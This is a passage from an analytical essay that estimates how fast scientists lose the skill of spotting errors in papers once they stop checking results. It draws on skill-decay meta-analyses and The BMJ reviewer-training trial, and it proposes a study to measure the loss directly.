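The benefit of partial practice is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations a month. After a year, she would find 0.8 errors at the low end and 2.1 at the high end, where practice would cancel the monthly loss and leave only the drop at zero months.

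The height of the plateau matters more later. If it were 45% (close to what doctors retained of basic science) instead of 70%, she would find 1.5 errors after five years. If it were 95% (closer to what people who had studied calculus retained of algebra), she would find 2.5. Finding out which of these her research training resembles would therefore improve the estimate more than measuring the monthly rate more precisely.

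### Newly trained people and physical tasks

The average rate comes mostly from people who had recently learned a physical task, whereas the biologist is an experienced scientist doing mental work. Experience tends to slow the loss of a skill, but mental skills tend to fade faster than physical ones.

Experienced people probably lose less, as the results for naval aviators and former students of Spanish suggest, so the no-use case probably overstates her loss.

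Mental skills, however, seem to fade faster than physical ones. The 1998 meta-analysis put the gap at 0.40 standard deviations. Adding that to the loss after six months without use gives a total loss of 1.12 standard deviations, or 2.13 errors. She would then find 0.45 errors, slightly fewer than the untrained reader.

That result is hard to believe. Scientists go away for six months or a year to have children, recover from an illness or run a department, and it would be surprising if they came back reading papers like laypeople. Nobody seems to have tested them, and they may have lost more skill than they realize. But a method that predicts a scientist will read papers like a layperson after six months has probably been applied beyond the cases where it works.

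The type of task may explain part of the problem. Accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on other tasks, by 0.11 standard deviations a month. Real-world tasks supplied two-thirds of Tatel's results. If the average of 0.078 weights the two groups by their share of the results, the real-world rate is about 0.04 a month (0.078 − 0.11 ÷ 3). At that rate, she would find about 1.2 errors after a year without use. This estimate is rough because it ignores any differences between the groups in interval length or in the drop at zero months.

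The no-use case fits the biologist less well than it fits a doctoral student who has just taken a methods course and never applies it. The plateau case is more believable for someone with ten years of experience, provided she did plenty of checking herself during those years.

### Experts and trainees differ by different amounts

The linear cases convert a loss in standard deviations into errors by multiplying it by 1.9, the standard deviation among *The BMJ*'s reviewers. But the original studies measured losses relative to the spread among trainees on other tests. If reviewers' scores vary more than those trainees' scores did, multiplying by 1.9 overstates the loss.

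There are signs that this has happened. On average, people gained 1.49 standard deviations from training. With a standard deviation of 1.9 errors, that gain would be 2.83 errors, which is more than the reviewers found, so it would imply that they found a negative number of errors before training.

Luck probably accounts for some of the spread. Suppose all the reviewers were equally skilled and each had a 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors. Their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.4, simply because some would be luckier than others:

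√(9 × 0.287 × 0.713) = 1.36

Removing luck from the observed spread leaves about 1.3 for real differences in skill (√(1.9² − 1.36²) = 1.33). Some errors were harder to find than others, so luck probably contributed a little less than 1.36. Other tests of skill also contain luck, so it would be wrong to remove all of it only from this one. A fair value is therefore between 1.3 and 1.9, which gives between 0.5 and 1.0 errors after a year without use.

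The scores also can't fall below zero. A bell curve with this average and spread would put about 9% of reviewers below zero, so the true distribution must be lopsided. A reviewer who finds one error can drop by at most one, so the average loss can't be a full 1.9 if many reviewers score that low.

Calculating the loss as a share of the gain removes the need for the standard deviation of reviewers. By the average line, people lose 1.18 of the 1.49 standard deviations they gained, or 79%, after a year. The biologist would keep 21% of the 2.08 errors she finds beyond an untrained reader's 0.5, so she would find 0.9 (0.5 + 0.43). She would find 1.6 after six months and reach the untrained level after about 16 months instead of 11. This method is better, but it depends more heavily on the guess about what an untrained reader would find.

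### Practice from teaching and reviewing

Even if scientists stopped checking their own results, many would still lecture, supervise students and review papers. This is the best reason to doubt the no-use case, and it means the estimate for most working scientists should assume at least partial practice.

Reviewing for one journal doesn't provide much practice, though. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) covers 2,856 reviews that 306 people wrote for a specialty journal over four years, or about 2.3 reviews per person per year. Many of them presumably reviewed for other journals too, but someone who reviews only for one at this rate practices less often than people who had quarterly CPR sessions, many of whom still fell short of a high standard.

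Reviewing is also practice with little correction. A reviewer may see what the other reviewers wrote, but nobody can tell her about an error they all missed. The students who planned flights with a slide rule had the same problem.

The evidence on whether reviewers improve is mixed. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, untrained reviewers who completed the third paper raised the quality of their reviews by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant gain. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites research in which reviewers' performance declined with time. These reviewers were still reviewing, so it is unsafe to assume that a scientist who reviews papers is keeping her skill up. But the decline could come from age, boredom or a heavier workload, so it doesn't prove that reviewing fails to maintain the skill.

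Teaching probably preserves some checking skills better than others. A lecturer who explains the same statistical test every autumn will remember it, and marking students' work gives her practice at finding errors. But students tend to make familiar mistakes in exercises with known answers, so she gets less practice at judging whether a surprising result in a new field could be true.

The objection also assumes that people will keep reviewing by hand. According to *Position*, submissions to two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, grew more than tenfold between 2014 and 2024, but the number of reviewers did not keep pace. That could give each reviewer more practice, or it could lead organisers to use software instead. If software took over reviewing, scientists would lose one of their last regular occasions for checking results, and those who had already stopped checking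 their own would move from partial practice towards none.

*Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* raises a more general version of this concern, in which losing skills forces reviewers to depend on AI. The dependence could just as easily come first, because overloaded reviewers have a reason to use AI even when their skills are intact.

### A study that could replace the estimate

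Researchers could test this directly by giving scientists papers from their own field with planted errors, before and after a period in which some of the scientists stop checking results. The papers should include derivations, data and code as well as descriptions of methods, so that the researchers can score the five parts of checking separately. Some papers should have no planted errors, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

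Every paper should appear equally often at each test date. In *The BMJ* trial, everyone read the same three papers in the same order, so nobody can tell whether reviewers had improved by the third paper or that paper was easier.

No one could order scientists to stop checking results for five years, but a university or company introducing an automated checker could randomly choose which research groups received it first. Some of those groups would rely on its reports, others would have to record their own judgement before seeing them, and the groups still waiting would keep checking by hand. Scientists who had moved into administration could serve as examples of people who stopped checking entirely, though they chose to move and may already have differed from their colleagues.

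The researchers would test separate groups after 6, 12, 24 and 60 months, without software help or feedback. Everyone should take a second test after a week of practice, to show how quickly any lost skill returns.

Such a study would need about 230 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half an error between them, if everyone read one paper. If everyone read three, luck would affect the results less, and about 150 people per group would be enough. The researchers would also have to work hard to keep the weaker checkers from dropping out, as they tended to do in *The BMJ* trial.

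A cheaper first step would be to add a delayed test to an existing course. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course* describes an 18-week course in Berlin in which doctoral students reviewed real manuscripts under consideration at *The BMJ*. Two of the journal's editors rated reviews that 80 students wrote before and after the course. Testing the same students a year later, and asking how many papers they had reviewed since, would show how fast newly trained scientists lose the skill. It would also show how much trainees differ, which the linear cases do not.

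Established scientists would still have to be studied separately, but the study wouldn't have to run for five years to be useful. At six months, the predicted figure is 1.2 errors per paper in the no-use case and 2.4 in the plateau case. Forty people in each group would probably be enough to detect that difference.
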